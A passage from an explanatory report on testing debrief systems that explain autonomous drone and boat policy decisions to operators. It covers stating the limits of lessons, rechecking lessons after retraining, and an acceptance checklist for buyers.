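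Explaining decisions in a debrief is harder because it happens after one mission and before another. The Social Security study suggests that it can still work, since its explanations also came after each answer and people did better afterwards than with empty ones. But the lessons in that study were simple enough to fit in a sentence, like "Warm the battery before a cold flight." Choosing a drone to carry a heavy load through a narrow valley in gusty wind is more complicated, and closer to the tasks in COGLE.

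For complicated choices, the team should therefore use the debrief in planning. The engineer can simulate the vehicle's policy on the proposed mission and explain to the operator what the vehicle is likely to do. The team should test these advance explanations too, and include some wrong ones, because people may accept wrong explanations as readily as the chat users accepted wrong verdicts about drone security alerts.

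### When a lesson stops applying

A correct lesson can fail when conditions change. *xSRL* (2024) reports that one agent's action fidelity, a measure of how well explanations matched its actions, fell to 42.8% when an attacker interfered with the agent. Ordinary changes, such as a new site or season, could also take a vehicle outside the conditions the debrief covered. Every lesson should include its limits, for example "tested at 13.8 to 14.8 volts, in winds up to 10 metres per second, with policy version 3". Evaluators testing the debrief should also ask operators about conditions outside those limits, where the right answer may be "I don't know".

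Retraining is a bigger problem because it can change any of the policy's decisions, including those the developers didn't mean to change. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell if an update helped. They analysed results from 280 people who corrected the moves of a learned agent in a simple grid game. After each round, the software offered a different policy that better matched their corrections. Most participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

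When the new policy was worse overall, people who watched both policies in the scene they had just corrected made the right choice only 42.0% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. People who watched a scene where the two policies' scores differed most were right 72.7% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations.

This has an awkward consequence for debriefs. The obvious way to check a new policy is to replay the decisions that operators have already reviewed, but these are like the scenes that participants had just corrected. The developers may have fixed exactly those decisions while making others worse. Replaying them is still the right way to find out whether old lessons hold, as long as the team also looks elsewhere:

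1. Collect the recorded inputs, the replay results and the lesson for each reviewed decision.
2. Run the new version on the same inputs. If it has internal memory, start from launch so that it builds up its own, because the old version's stored numbers may mean nothing to it.
3. Repeat the replays that established the cause. The new version may choose the same action for a different reason.
4. Mark each lesson as confirmed, changed or untested, and tell the operators who rely on it.
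5. Search in simulation for situations where the old and new versions differ most, and show these to the operators side by side.

If the new version needs different inputs, such as larger camera images, the engineer must rebuild them from the original sensor data. If that data no longer exists, the lesson remains untested.

The table shows three possible results for the survey boat, whose old policy turned back because of a false current reading.

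| Version | Turnarounds in 100 replays, logged current | Turnarounds in 100 replays, buoy's figure | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 91 | 12 | The false reading caused the turnaround |
| New, result A | 88 | 15 | The lesson still holds, and the small differences could be chance |
| New, result B | 90 | 86 | The boat still turns back, but the current is no longer the main reason |
| New, result C | 20 | 10 | The boat now usually continues, and would run out of power if the logged current were real |

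A team that checked only whether the boat still turned back would miss the change in result B. Result C is the overcorrection warned against in the original debrief, so the operator should report it to the developer and keep the boat out of strong currents in the meantime.

### An acceptance checklist

Before testing a debrief system, the buyer should choose the missions, write down the pass marks and keep the planted faults secret from the supplier. The test participants should be operators who will use the system.

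| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| It finds known faults without inventing others | Plant faults in some missions and leave others sound |
| The reasons it gives affect the decision | Change each cited cause in replays that the supplier did not choose |
| It gives consistent reasons | Submit the same log twice, with the question reworded |
| Its explanations apply beyond the decisions reviewed | Predict held-back decisions, with a separate score for turnarounds |
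| It explains behaviour that common sense would not predict | Include a policy with an odd habit, such as turning back when the sun is low |
| Operators understand the vehicle better | Compare their predictions with those of operators who saw only the map and video |
| Operators make better choices | Have both groups choose a vehicle and its limits for a new mission, then simulate the results |
| Operators know when they might be wrong | Compare their confidence with their accuracy, including on some wrong explanations |
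| Lessons have stated limits | Ask about conditions that the debrief did not cover |
| Lessons don't outlive the policy | Install a retrained version, replay the reviewed decisions, and find where the versions differ most |

If there is time for only one trial, the buyer should plant several faults, hold debriefs with and without the system's explanations, and have the operators plan the next mission. This tests whether the system finds the real cause and whether operators can act on it. The planning step is needed because an operator may correctly blame the voltage sensor but still send the drone out again without repairing it, in which case the explanation was not useful.
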